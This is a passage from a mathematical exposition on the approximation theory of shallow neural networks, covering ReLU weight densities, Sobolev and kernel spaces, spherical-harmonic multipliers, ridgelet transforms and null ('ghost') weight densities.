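while the output weights still add up to at most a constant times V. Bach had already obtained this exponent for ReLU with tools from discrepancy theory. Siegel and Xu prove it for every k and show that it is the best possible exponent for networks with bounded output weights. They do this by constructing a large family of nearly orthogonal functions, all of total variation at most 1.

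Now suppose that we must choose n functions before seeing f and can adjust only their coefficients afterwards. The smallest achievable worst-case error over all f with total variation at most 1 is of order n^(−(2k+1)/(2d)), without the factor n^(−1/2). Single neurons are the hardest targets because the distance from f to a fixed linear space is a convex function of f, so an average of neurons is never further from the space than the furthest neuron in it. Interpolation helps approximate a single neuron that lies between the chosen ones, but averaging can't reduce the error further because there is only one neuron.

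For ReLU, the exponents are:

| d | Exponent, neurons chosen for f | Increase in n for a tenth of the error | Exponent, functions fixed in advance | Increase in n for a tenth of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.3 times | 0.75 | 22 times |
| 10 | 0.65 | 35 times | 0.15 | 4.6 million times |
| 100 | 0.515 | 87 times | 0.015 | 5 × 10⁶⁶ times |

Plain sampling needs 100 times as many neurons to reduce the error tenfold, in every dimension. The refinement multiplies the error bound by an extra factor of n^(−3/(2d)), which helps little in high dimensions. With a million neurons, this factor is about 1/8 for d = 10 but 0.81 for d = 100. Siegel and Xu also warn that the constants in their bound may be quite large.

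### Isolated neurons and spread-out weight

If we spread a total weight of 1 evenly over a patch of the cylinder with area ε, the total variation is 1 for every ε, but the integral of α² is 1/ε, which tends to infinity as the patch shrinks to a single neuron. A network with a square-integrable density therefore has to spread its weight over a continuum of directions and cannot contain an isolated neuron.

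The functions that such densities produce form a kernel space, also called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a space of functions with an inner product in which f(x) depends continuously on f for each x. The kernel here is

K(x, y) = ∫ ∫ max(0, w·x − b) max(0, w·y − b) db dw

with the offsets restricted to a bounded interval. Fitting data in a kernel space is a linear problem, which explains much of the interest in whether some kernel could reproduce what a network with a weight penalty does.

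No kernel has the R-norm as its norm. Every norm that comes from an inner product satisfies the parallelogram law,

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖²

Let f and g be ReLU neurons with output weight 1 and creases on different hyperplanes. Each has R-norm 1, and because the creases cannot cancel, f + g and f − g both have R-norm 2. The R-norm therefore fails the parallelogram law, since ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 8 but 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖² = 4. Ongie and colleagues give this argument for two neurons with offset zero and distinct directions, but it also requires that the directions not be opposite. If f = max(0, w·x) and g = max(0, −w·x), then f + g = |w·x| has R-norm 2 and f − g = w·x has R-norm 0, so both sides equal 4 and the law holds.

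By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a square-integrable density on a bounded piece of the cylinder also has finite total variation. The kernel space is therefore contained in the space of functions with finite total variation, usually called the variation space.

### Square-integrable densities and Sobolev spaces

He and Tian show that the functions with a square-integrable density are exactly those in a Sobolev space. A function f belongs to the Sobolev space of order s if the integral of (1 + |ξ|²)^s |f̂(ξ)|² is finite. For a whole number s, this means that f and its derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, but the definition also allows fractional s.

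The proof on the whole space takes a few lines. For the activation max(0, t)^k/k!, the density that their inversion operator returns has the Fourier transform

γ_d (iω)^(k+1) |ω|^(d−1) f̂(ωw)

in the offset. Squaring its absolute value gives the factor |ω|^(2k+2d). Changing from (w, ω) to ξ = ωw uses up |ω|^(d−1) of this and leaves |ω|^(2k+d+1). By Parseval's identity, which equates the integral of a squared function with that of its squared transform,

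∫ ∫ |α(w, b)|² db dw = γ_d (2π)^(−d) ∫ |ξ|^(2s) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ, with s = k + (d+1)/2

For the three-dimensional Gaussian and ReLU, s = 3 and both sides equal 0.926. The activation contributes k + 1 derivatives to the order s, and back-projection contributes (d − 1)/2 because it smooths its input by that amount.

For a function f on a bounded region, He and Tian extend f to a function on the whole space that vanishes far away, then compute the extension's density. On the region, neurons whose creases lie far outside it are polynomials of degree at most k, as is any part of f that the inversion does not recover. Neurons that are active on the whole region can replace these polynomials. The functions with a square-integrable density on a bounded interval of offsets are therefore exactly those in the Sobolev space of order k + (d+1)/2.

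For ReLU this order is (d + 3)/2, which is 6.5 for d = 10 and 51.5 for d = 100. A ReLU neuron has fewer than 1.5 derivatives in this sense, so it falls far outside the space.

### Other exponents

Square-integrability is one choice from a family. For any p between 1 and infinity, one can require the integral of |α|^p to be finite. Values of p near 1 come close to total variation. He and Tian show that for p ≠ 2 the resulting function space is no longer a Sobolev space but lies between two of them. Let

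δ = (d − 1)|1/p − 1/2|

and measure the derivatives of f in the same p-th power sense. Every function of order k + (d+1)/2 + δ has a density of the required kind, and every function with such a density has order at least k + (d+1)/2 − δ. The gap between the two orders is 2δ, and neither order can be improved. With d = 3, k = 1 and p = 4, δ is ½ and the orders are 3.5 and 2.5. For d = 1 there is no gap.

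The gap arises because Parseval's identity has no counterpart for p ≠ 2. The Radon transform still smooths functions, but by a theorem of Seeger, Sogge and Stein it gains only (d − 1)/2 − δ derivatives. Computing the density from f loses δ derivatives, and so does computing f from the density.

A scaling calculation shows what goes wrong in the second step. Let the density oscillate in b on a scale h and be concentrated near b = 0 in every direction, so that all the creases pass within about h of the origin. The density's norm is of order h^(1/p). Each direction contributes a pulse of width h and height h^(k+1), and the pulses add up in a ball of radius h around the origin. Taking r derivatives there multiplies the height by h^(−r), so the norm of the derivatives is at least of order h^(k+1−r+d/p). For this to stay below a constant times h^(1/p) as h shrinks, r can be at most k + 1 + (d −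 1)/p, which is the lower order for p > 2. For p < 2, the limiting case is a density on a patch of size h around one pair (w, b), which is nearly an isolated neuron.

As p tends to 1, the two orders tend to k + d and k + 1. For ReLU the upper order tends to d + 1, the number of integrable derivatives that the sufficient condition for finite R-norm requires. He and Tian leave the endpoint p = 1 open, and their methods do not extend to it directly.

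### Neurons chosen in advance

Single neurons make functions fixed in advance perform so badly on the variation space, and the kernel space contains none. Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, had earlier found the same Sobolev space by a different method, using spherical harmonics. They fix n neurons spread evenly over the parameters and fit only the output weights by least squares. For functions in the Sobolev space the error is of order n^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)), the same exponent that freely chosen neurons achieve on the variation space. The root-mean-square size of the output weights is at most of order 1/n, so the sum of their absolute values stays bounded as n grows.

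A network can therefore approximate a smooth function at the optimal rate with directions that have nothing to do with the function.

Many practical methods draw the fixed neurons at random. Liu and colleagues show that uniformly random neurons achieve the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, and argue that these methods work because random neurons are nearly evenly spread, not because of the randomness. He and Tian remove the logarithm in n by combining a fixed grid of neurons with n random ones. The grid handles the interpolation and the random neurons handle the remaining error, as in Siegel and Xu's construction. Their guarantee holds with high probability for a target chosen before the random draw, but it doesn't provide one set of neurons that works for all targets.

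They also compare neuron placements numerically. The target is the product of sin(πx_i/2) over all coordinates on the cube [−1, 1]^d, for d from 2 to 6. The activation is ReLU³, the widths range from 16 to 2,048, and each setting uses 13 random seeds. A least-squares fit determines the output weights. Purely random neurons are consistently the least accurate. The fixed grid is the most accurate or close to it, and an equal mixture of grid and random neurons falls between the two in four of the five dimensions.

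These tests measure only mean-square error on a very smooth target, so they don't cover the results for p ≠ 2. They also omit networks with free directions, which would suit this target well. For d = 2 the target equals ½cos(π(x_1 − x_2)/2) − ½cos(π(x_1 + x_2)/2), a sum of two ridge functions along the diagonals, and for d = 6 it is a sum of 32. A network with free directions could use only these few directions for its neurons, whereas the grid and the random draw spread them over the whole sphere.

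### Rates for less smooth functions

Mao, Siegel and Xu (2024), in *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces*, use the Radon transform to derive rates for functions with fewer derivatives. They first show that the Sobolev space of order k + (d+1)/2 lies in the variation space. Filtered back-projection writes f as an integral of profiles p_w(w·x). By Taylor's formula with remainder, each profile is a polynomial plus

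(1/k!) ∫ p_w^(k+1)(b) max(0, w·x − b)^k db

so the (k+1)-th derivative of the profile is the weight density, up to the factor 1/k!. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its total variation by its mean square, and the slice theorem turns that into the Sobolev norm.

Let f have only s derivatives, with s below k + (d+1)/2. Blurring f on a scale ε = n^(−1/d) changes it by an amount of order ε^s. The blurred function is smooth enough to lie in the variation space, although its norm there grows as ε shrinks. Approximating it with n neurons gives an error of the same order as the blurring, so the total error is of order n^(−s/d), as in Yang and Zhou's result for ReLU. Mao and colleagues prove this with error and smoothness both measured in L^p for any p ≥ 2, including p = ∞, the maximum error.

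The rate n^(−s/d) is standard for functions with s derivatives in d dimensions. For functions of order k + (d+1)/2, the exponent stays above ½ only because the required number of derivatives grows with d. It is still surprising that piecewise linear functions can exploit so much smoothness. Liu and colleagues point out that piecewise polynomials of degree k on an ordinary mesh with n cells can do no better than n^(−(k+1)/d). For piecewise linear functions in 10 dimensions, that exponent is 0.2, compared with 0.65 for a ReLU network. The network can have many more pieces because n hyperplanes can divide the space into on the order of n^d regions.

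If the profiles are also free, as in the classical theory of ridge functions, n directions give an error of order n^(−s/(d−1)). Fixing the activation therefore worsens the rate about as much as adding one dimension would. For targets with more than k + (d+1)/2 derivatives, the best rate is unknown, and Mao and colleagues expect it to be much worse than n^(−s/d). Most cases with smoothness measured for p < 2 are also open.

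### Gaussian kernels on the whole space

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2). Its space consists of sums of Gaussian bumps a_i K(x, x_i) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is the sum of a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs. On a bounded region these functions have square-integrable derivatives of every order, so they belong to the Sobolev space of order k + (d+1)/2 and have finite total variation. A ReLU neuron also has finite total variation, but it isn't in the Gaussian kernel's space because it isn't smooth.

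On the whole space, neither the Gaussian kernel space nor the space of functions with finite R-norm contains the other. Kumar, Parhi and Belkin (2025), in *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks*, prove for odd d that some functions in the Gaussian kernel space have infinite R-norm. Their example is a sum of Gaussian bumps with centres far apart, where the i-th bump has height 1/i. Distant bumps barely interact in the kernel norm, so its square is close to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The R-norm instead adds the absolute values of the neurons' weights. For directions w that are not nearly perpendicular to the line of centres, the bumps use neurons with well-separated offsets, so their weights cannot cancel. In three dimensions, with very wide spacing, the R-norm is close to 7.02 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which diverges slowly. The sum of the first thousand bumps has a kernel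 norm of about 1.28 and an R-norm of about 52.5.

Kumar and colleagues describe these as functions on which kernel methods can do strictly better than networks. But the theorem compares norms and doesn't bound the error of either method for a given number of neurons, bumps or samples. The network norm is infinite only because the function has infinitely many bumps that move off to infinity. On any fixed ball, the function has a finite network norm, and n sampled neurons approximate it with an error of order n^(−1/2) or better.

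## Networks without offsets: functions on the sphere

He and Tian stay on the cylinder, where ordinary Fourier transforms are enough. Earlier results on square-integrable weights, including those of Liu and colleagues, came from a setting in which inputs and weights both lie on a sphere. The simplest network of this kind has no offsets:

f(x) = ∫ max(0, w·x) dα(w)

Without offsets, α is a measure on the unit sphere alone, and every crease passes through the origin. Scaling x by a positive factor scales f(x) by the same factor, so the values of f on the unit sphere determine it everywhere, and we can take x to be a unit vector too. The network then maps the weight density, a function on the sphere, to the restriction of f to the sphere.

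### One multiplier for each degree

Spherical harmonics are the sphere's version of sines and cosines. A harmonic of degree ℓ is a homogeneous polynomial of degree ℓ whose Laplacian is zero, restricted to the unit sphere. In the plane, these are the linear combinations of cos ℓθ and sin ℓθ. In three dimensions, x, y and z have degree 1, and xyz has degree 3. Harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal, and every square-integrable function on the sphere is a sum of harmonics. The smoother the function, the faster its coefficients decay. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) gives a short introduction.

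If the weight density is a harmonic Y of degree ℓ, the network computes a multiple of Y:

∫ σ(w·x) Y(w) dw = λ_ℓ Y(x)

This is the Funk–Hecke formula. The multiplier λ_ℓ depends on the activation and the degree, but it is the same for all harmonics of that degree. The reason is symmetry. If we rotate the weights, f rotates with them, and rotations mix the harmonics of one degree so thoroughly that a map with this property has to multiply them all by the same number. According to *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks* (2026), which averages over the sphere where we integrate, the number is

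λ_ℓ = A ∫ σ(t) P_ℓ(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, with t from −1 to 1

Here P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ for dimension d, scaled so that P_ℓ(1) = 1. The constant A is the area of the unit sphere in d − 1 dimensions, which is 2 for d = 2 and 2π for d = 3.

To find the weights, we would split f into harmonics and divide the part of degree ℓ by λ_ℓ. This fails where λ_ℓ is zero and amplifies errors where λ_ℓ is small, and both happen with ReLU.

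### The circle

For d = 2, let w have angle φ and x have angle θ, so that w·x = cos(θ − φ). The Funk–Hecke formula is then the convolution theorem for Fourier series. Bach computes the multipliers, which in the present normalisation are

λ_ℓ = ∫ cos η cos ℓη dη = −2 cos(ℓπ/2)/(ℓ² − 1), with η from −π/2 to π/2

for ℓ ≠ 1, and λ_1 = π/2. If ℓ is odd and at least 3, cos(ℓπ/2) is zero and so is λ_ℓ. The Fourier series of a single neuron is therefore

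max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

with no terms in cos 3θ, cos 5θ and so on.

A network with the weight density cos 3φ computes the zero function, although the density's total variation is 4. The density has opposite values at φ and φ + π, so the creases cancel in pairs, as on the cylinder. Each pair leaves only the term cos(θ − φ), weighted by cos 3φ, and these terms integrate to zero.

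Finite networks can cancel in the same way. Suppose two networks each have three neurons with output weight 1, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in the first and at 60°, 180° and 300° in the second. Their difference is cos θ + cos(θ − 120°) + cos(θ − 240°), which is zero, so they compute the same function even though they share no directions.

We can recover the even degrees by multiplying the part of f of degree ℓ by (ℓ² − 1)/2, up to sign, but this amplifies errors at high degrees. An error of 0.01 cos 20θ in f becomes an error of about 2 cos 20θ in the density. A single neuron of weight 1, viewed as a point mass on the circle, has Fourier coefficients of only 1/π, or about 0.32, at every degree, so this error would hide the neuron's contribution at degree 20.

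Differentiating gives the same inversion without Fourier series. The function max(0, cos θ) satisfies f″ + f = 0 except at its creases, θ = 90° and θ = −90°, where the slope jumps by 1. For a whole network this gives

f″(θ) + f(θ) = α(θ + 90°) + α(θ − 90°)

The right side is the total weight of the neurons with a crease at θ. The factor ℓ² − 1 comes from the second derivative.

### Great circles and the Funk transform

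The last equation has a counterpart in every dimension. Let Δ_S be the Laplacian on the sphere, also called the Laplace–Beltrami operator. If a function u satisfies u(cx) = c·u(x) for positive c, then on the unit sphere its ordinary Laplacian equals (Δ_S + d − 1)u. The function |w·x| has this property, and its ordinary Laplacian is 2δ(w·x) because its slope jumps by 2 across the crease. Hence

(Δ_S + d − 1)|w·x| = 2δ(w·x)

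This is one case of an identity for general powers of |w·x| that Rubin (2020), in *The Fourier Transform Approach to Inversion of lambda-Cosine and Funk Transforms*, proves by a similar argument. Since max(0, t) = ½|t| + ½t and the operator Δ_S + d − 1 sends linear functions to zero, a ReLU network satisfies

(Δ_S + d − 1) f(x) = ∫ δ(w·x) dα(w)

The right side integrates α over all directions perpendicular to x, which form a great circle when d = 3. This is the Funk transform of α. *Funk, Cosine, and Sine Transforms on Stiefel and Grassmann manifolds* (2010) describes how Paul Funk studied it for functions on the ordinary sphere and gave two ways to invert it. The map from α to ∫ |w·x| dα(w) is called the cosine transform, a name due to Erwin Lutwak. So a ReLU network without offsets is half a cosine transform plus a linear function, and differentiating it leaves a Funk transform. As in networks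 with offsets, the Laplacian of f gives the total weight of all creases through x, but here every crease also passes through the origin.

We can now read off the multipliers in any dimension. The operator Δ_S multiplies degree ℓ by −ℓ(ℓ + d − 2). By the Funk–Hecke formula with σ = δ, the Funk transform multiplies it by A·P_ℓ(0). For ℓ ≠ 1, dividing gives

λ_ℓ = −A P_ℓ(0) / ((ℓ − 1)(ℓ + d − 1))

For odd ℓ, the polynomial P_ℓ is odd, so P_ℓ(0) = 0. For even ℓ, P_ℓ(0) shrinks like ℓ^(−(d−2)/2), so λ_ℓ shrinks like ℓ^(−(d+2)/2). The crease of the ReLU contributes a factor of ℓ^(−2) to this decay, and averaging over great circles contributes the remaining ℓ^(−(d−2)/2).

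| Degree ℓ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ_ℓ for d = 2 | 2 | 1.571 | 0.667 | 0 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.057 |
| λ_ℓ for d = 3 | 3.142 | 2.094 | 0.785 | 0 | −0.131 | 0 | 0.049 |

Noise becomes a bigger problem as d grows. In the plane, inversion amplifies an error of degree 10 33 times as much as an error of degree 2. For d = 10, the ratio is about 600.

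Bach shows that for the activation max(0, t)^k, the multiplier at degree ℓ vanishes when ℓ is greater than k and has the same parity as k. For step neurons (k = 0), it therefore vanishes at even degrees from 2 upwards but not at odd degrees, which is consistent with the odd density in Ito's formula.

To recover the even part of α, we still have to invert the Funk transform F. If d is even, a polynomial in Δ_S does this, by a formula that Rubin credits to Helgason. For d = 4, the complete inversion is

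α_even = (1 − Δ_S) F (Δ_S + 3) f / (16π²)

Everything here except F is a derivative, so the weight at w depends only on f near the crease w·x = 0. If d is odd, Rubin's formula replaces F with an integral over the whole sphere with weight log(1/|w·x|), so the weight at w also depends on f far from the crease. In either case, the inversion works for every smooth even f, and each such f has exactly one smooth even weight density, because the cosine transform maps the smooth even functions on the sphere one-to-one onto themselves, as *Some Inversion Formulas for the Cone Transform* (2015) notes.

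### Functions out of reach

The vanishing multipliers also limit what the network can compute. For any weight measure,

f(x) − f(−x) = ∫ w·x dα(w)

which is linear in x. No amount of width gets around this. At the corners of a cube, for example, the function xyz gives three-bit parity. It is odd and orthogonal to all linear functions there, so the best least-squares fit by a network without offsets is the zero function.

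In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding statement for odd harmonics and test it on the circle. They fit a network with 2,000 hidden units and no offsets to 51 points of cos 3θ, keeping the hidden weights fixed at random values and optimising the output weights. The network passes through all 51 points but is badly wrong between them. This is possible because even frequencies can match odd ones on a finite set of points. At 51 equally spaced points, for instance, cos 48θ equals cos 3θ. With 50 equally spaced points, the set would contain the opposite of every point, and the network could not fit the data at all.

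They also trained a network of 4,000 units by gradient descent on 1,001 points. Without offsets, 1,800 iterations did not significantly change the error on odd frequencies from 3 upwards. With offsets, the network learned odd and even frequencies at similar rates, and the number of iterations needed grew roughly as the square of the frequency. Their explanation relies on the lazy limit, in which the hidden weights hardly change.

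Theorists sometimes avoid the problem by choosing suitable targets. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) studies networks without offsets on random functions on the sphere and sets the targets' odd coefficients to zero.

### What the odd degrees hide

As on the cylinder, f determines the combined weight at each crease but not how that weight is split between the two sides. The odd-degree part of α describes this split, and it affects f only through its degree-1 component, the vector ∫ w dα(w). On the circle, a density with degrees up to 20 has 41 Fourier coefficients. The function depends on 23 of them, and the other 18 describe only which side of its crease a neuron is active on.

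In a finite network, replacing a·max(0, w·x) by a·max(0, −w·x) changes f by −a w·x. Flipping a group of neurons in this way therefore leaves f unchanged exactly when the vectors a_i w_i in the group add up to zero. Flipping a single neuron always changes f, and so does flipping any group with linearly independent directions. Flipping the three neurons at 120° to each other leaves f unchanged, because their vectors a_i w_i add up to zero.

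Bach describes a geometric picture that makes this easy to see. The neuron max(0, t·x) equals the largest value of y·x over points y on the line segment from 0 to t. A sum of such neurons equals the largest value of y·x over a zonotope, the set of all sums of one point from each segment. Flipping a neuron replaces t by −t, which moves its segment by −t. So flipping neurons only moves the zonotope, and f stays the same if the moves cancel. Both three-neuron networks on the circle give the same regular hexagon centred at the origin. With infinite width, the zonotopes become convex bodies called zonoids, and neurons with negative output weights form a second body to subtract from the first. Approximating a wide network by a narrow one then amounts to approximating zonoids by zonotopes with few segments, and Bach takes his bound on the number of neurons from existing work on that problem.

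### Putting the offset back

To restore the offsets, append a constant 1 to the input. Since w·x − b = (w, −b)·(x, 1), a network with offsets in d dimensions is a network without offsets in d + 1 dimensions. Scale both vectors to length 1:

v = (w, −b)/√(1 + b²) and z = (x, 1)/√(1 + |x|²)

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so f(x) = √(1 + |x|²) g(z), where g is a network without offsets on the sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The input space maps to the open upper half of this sphere, and the unit ball maps to the cap within 45° of the top. Each hyperplane w·x = b becomes part of the great sphere perpendicular to v.

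This change of variables multiplies each neuron's weight by √(1 + b²). A squared-weight penalty that includes the offsets therefore leads to a total variation penalty on the higher sphere.

The missing odd degrees no longer restrict f, because z and −z never both correspond to inputs. We can therefore choose g on the lower half of the sphere so that g(−z) = g(z). Bach does this for functions on a ball, first multiplying g by a smooth factor that is 1 on the cap and falls to 0 before the equator. Even cos 3θ on the circle can then be represented. But the odd degrees of the weights still cannot be recovered from f. The point −v stands for the direction −w and the offset −b, so the missing information is again the side of the crease, as on the cylinder.

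For inputs in d dimensions, the multipliers on the higher sphere shrink like ℓ^(−(d+3)/2). The sum of (g_ℓ/λ_ℓ)² is finite when g has (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives. Bach concludes that a function with at least this many bounded derivatives on a ball has a square-integrable weight density. According to He and Tian, the exact Sobolev description by Liu and colleagues goes back to this computation.

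If a function g has only a bounded slope, dividing by λ_ℓ may give a divergent sum. Bach therefore multiplies the part of degree ℓ by r^ℓ, with r slightly less than 1, before dividing. This replaces g by an average over nearby points, which changes it by at most about (1 − r) log(1/(1 − r)), while the weight grows at most like (1 − r)^(−(d+1)/2). With a total weight of δ, the error is of order δ^(−2/(d+1)) log δ. Yang and Zhou's *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) has the same trade-off, apart from the logarithm, and also starts by moving the problem to the sphere.

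The degrees where the multiplier λ_ℓ vanishes need separate treatment when a finite sum replaces the integral over neurons. *Convergence of Least Squares Methods for PDEs on R^d* (2026), which solves differential equations with fixed neurons, extends the target to the whole sphere with the parity that the activation can produce. The target and the finite network then both have no component in those degrees, so they cause no error.

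Bach studied total variation mainly because it can exploit hidden structure. Suppose f depends on x only through s unknown directions. The weights can then lie on the lower-dimensional sphere in the span of those directions and the appended constant, and the smoothness required of f depends on s instead of d. This concentration is possible with total variation but not with a square-integrable density. For functions with bounded slope, his bound on the excess prediction error after n samples is of order n^(−1/(s+3)), up to a logarithm and a factor of √d, compared with n^(−1/(d+3)) without the structure. With s = 2 and d = 100, these rates are n^(−1/5) and n^(−1/103).

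The bound assumes that the learner finds the best network of a given total variation. The standard algorithm adds one neuron at a time, and Bach shows that finding the best neuron to add is NP-hard. He leaves open whether any polynomial-time method keeps the guarantee.

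## The ridgelet transform: weights for other activations

ReLU neurons whose weight vectors point the same way are multiples of each other, so unit vectors are enough. This fails for most activations. For example, tanh(5w·x) rises five times as steeply as tanh(w·x) and is not a multiple of it. A network with such an activation has a weight density α(a, b) over vectors a of every length, which is a space of d + 1 dimensions instead of d:

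f(x) = ∫ ∫ σ(a·x − b) α(a, b) da db

The extra dimension makes it easier to find weights for f, but it also leaves more weights to choose from. On the cylinder, finding them requires dividing by the activation's spectrum at every frequency, which fails for sigmoids. If a can have any length, steeper neurons supply the high frequencies, and we only have to divide by a single number.

### Building waves out of neurons

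The oldest formula of this kind is due to Irie and Miyake (1988) and Funahashi (1989), as Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2024), in *A unified Fourier slice method to derive ridgelet transform*, recount. Fix a and integrate over the offsets with an oscillating weight:

∫ σ(a·x − b) exp(ib) db = σ̂(1) exp(ia·x)

Infinitely many neurons with the same a thus add up to a wave of frequency a. By Fourier inversion, f is an integral of such waves, so the weight density

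f̂(a) exp(ib) / ((2π)^d σ̂(1))

produces f. The formula requires an integrable activation, which excludes tanh and ReLU. Its weights also have the same size at every offset, so their total variation is infinite.

The ridgelet transform avoids both problems by using a whole range of the activation's frequencies instead of only ω = 1. Let ρ be a real function of one variable, called the ridgelet function. The transform of f is

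R[f; ρ](a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(a·x − b) dx

Rf, without a ρ, still denotes the Radon transform. The ridgelet transform measures how strongly f correlates with the ridge function ρ(a·x − b), and the result is the output weight of the neuron σ(a·x − b). The functions ρ and σ can be quite different.

Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, derive this formula from the network itself. Let α̂(a, ω) be the Fourier transform of α(a, b) in b. For fixed a, the integral over b is a convolution with σ, so

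f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ ∫ α̂(a, ω) σ̂(ω) exp(iω a·x) da dω

The exponential is a wave with frequency ξ = ωa. Substitute a = ξ/ω, which brings in a factor |ω|^(−d), and compare the result with the Fourier inversion formula for f:

f̂(ξ) = (2π)^(d−1) ∫ α̂(ξ/ω, ω) σ̂(ω) |ω|^(−d) dω

For each ξ, this is a single equation for a whole function of ω, so it has many solutions. The simplest is a product of a function of ξ and a function of ω:

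α̂(ξ/ω, ω) = f̂(ξ) ρ̂(−ω)

Then f̂(ξ) comes out of the integral, and the right side equals A f̂(ξ) with

A(σ, ρ) = (2π)^(d−1) ∫ σ̂(ω) ρ̂(−ω) |ω|^(−d) dω

If A is finite and nonzero, ρ is admissible for σ, and we can rescale ρ so that A = 1. Setting ξ = ωa gives α̂(a, ω) = f̂(ωa) ρ̂(−ω), which is the Fourier transform in b of R[f; ρ](a, b). The network with weights R[f; ρ] therefore computes f.

### Which ridgelet functions are admissible

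The factor |ω|^(−d) is large near zero, so ρ̂ has to vanish there. The spectrum of ReLU is −1/ω² away from zero, so for a smooth, rapidly decaying ρ, the integral converges if ρ is orthogonal to all polynomials of degree up to d + 1. For tanh, whose spectrum grows only like 1/ω near zero, orthogonality up to degree d is enough.

No ρ works for a polynomial activation, because the Fourier transform of a polynomial is zero except at ω = 0. Sonoda and Murata (2015), in *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator*, leave that point out of the integral because its contribution can be ambiguous. For the activation σ(t) = t with one input, they give a ρ for which multiplying the three factors yields zero in one order and a nonzero number in another. Excluding polynomials loses nothing, since neurons with a polynomial activation of degree k add up to polynomials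 of degree at most k. The remaining activations include the step function, sigmoids, tanh, ReLU and its smooth variant softplus.

We can test the formula on the three-dimensional Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) with ReLU. Let ρ be a multiple of the sixth derivative of exp(−t²/2), scaled so that A = 1. The transform is

α(a, b) = (t⁶ − 15t⁴ + 45t² − 15) exp(−t²/2) / (4πs⁷)

with s = √(1 + |a|²) and t = b/s. To compare this with the earlier ReLU weights, rescale every neuron to a unit direction, which multiplies its output weight by |a|, and add up the neurons that then coincide. The powers of s cancel, and what remains is

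−(1/4π)(b⁴ − 6b² + 3) exp(−b²/2)

This is the density from the inversion formula of Ongie and colleagues. Every other even ρ with A = 1 gives the same density after merging. Merging reduces the sum of the absolute values of the rescaled weights from 8.66 to 7.02, because some neurons with the same crease have weights of opposite sign.

### Wavelets in the Radon domain

Write a = rw with a unit vector w and a length r. The ridge identity turns the ridgelet transform into

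R[f; ρ](rw, b) = ∫ Rf(w, t) ρ(rt − b) dt

For each direction w, this compares the hyperplane integrals of f with copies of ρ centred at t = b/r, with width proportional to 1/r. Comparing a signal with shifted and stretched copies of one short oscillation is a one-dimensional wavelet transform. So a ridgelet coefficient with a large r describes how f changes across a thin slab around the hyperplane w·x = b/r. Sonoda and Murata also show that the network undoes the two steps in reverse order, with an inverse wavelet transform in each direction and then a back-projection.

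Three people found the transform independently in the late 1990s. In *An integral representation of functions using three-layered networks and their approximation bounds* (1996), Murata used it to bound the error of a network with a given number of hidden units. Candès, who coined the name, and Rubin followed in 1998. Their definitions differ by a power of |a|, which is only a convention, and in the functions they allow. Murata's ρ vanishes outside a bounded interval and his activation is integrable, while Candès used the same rapidly decaying function for both ρ and the activation. In 2014, Kostadinova and colleagues extended the transform to very general f, but only with ridgelet functions orthogonal to every polynomial. None of these versions directly admits a sigmoid or ReLU. Sonoda and Murata admitted both by letting the activation grow and have corners as long as ρ is smooth and decays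 quickly.

Candès wanted weights that do not change abruptly when f changes slightly. The ridgelet transform has this property because, by Parseval's identity,

∫ ∫ |R[f; ρ](a, b)|² da db = B ∫ |f(x)|² dx

where the constant B depends only on ρ and d. A small mean-square error in f thus causes a proportionally small one in the weights. The ReLU inversion formula has no such guarantee, since it multiplies an error of frequency ν by |ν|^(d+1). The ridgelet transform moves such an error to neurons with |a| of order |ν|, and the large factor returns if we rescale them to unit directions.

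Stable weights are also less informative about directions. The two averages of |w·x| discussed earlier nearly agree on the unit disc but have no direction in common. If we cut both functions off outside the disc, their ridgelet transforms are nearly identical too. R[f; ρ] is also continuous in a and b whenever f is integrable and ρ is continuous and bounded, so it spreads the weight over a continuum of directions and can never return a finite network.

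The ridgelets ρ(a·x − b) are constant along hyperplanes, so they are not square-integrable. Donoho considers this the likely source of technical difficulties with discrete versions. In the plane, he replaces them with an orthonormal basis whose elements are averages of ridge functions over a range of angles, weighted by a wavelet in the angle. Each coefficient of a single ridge function in this basis is a wavelet coefficient of its profile times the value of an angular wavelet at its direction, so the large coefficients cluster around the true direction. If we keep only the N largest terms, weighted by the size of the basis functions on a disc, the maximum error on the disc falls like N^(−(s−1)) for profiles in a suitable smoothness class of order s > 1. Knowing the direction in advance would not improve this rate.

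Signal-processing researchers adopted ridgelets in the 2000s because ordinary wavelets in the plane locate points well but lines poorly. The search for better alternatives led to curvelets and several related systems.

### Weights that compute zero

If A(σ, ρ) = 0, the network with weights R[f; ρ] computes the zero function, whatever f is. The weights themselves are not zero unless f or ρ is. The difference between two distinct ridgelet functions with A = 1 is one such ρ. We can add these weights to any network without changing its output. Sonoda and colleagues call them "ghosts", after a 1981 paper by Louis and Törnig on images that a scanner cannot detect.

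Sonoda and Murata already knew that such weights exist. The 2026 paper proves that there are no others, within a suitable space of square-integrable weight densities. Its proof uses Fourier transforms, but we can describe the idea without them. Fix an input x and sort the neurons by the number z = a·x − b that they feed into the activation. The total weight at z is

P(x, z) = ∫ α(a, a·x − z) da

and the network's output is

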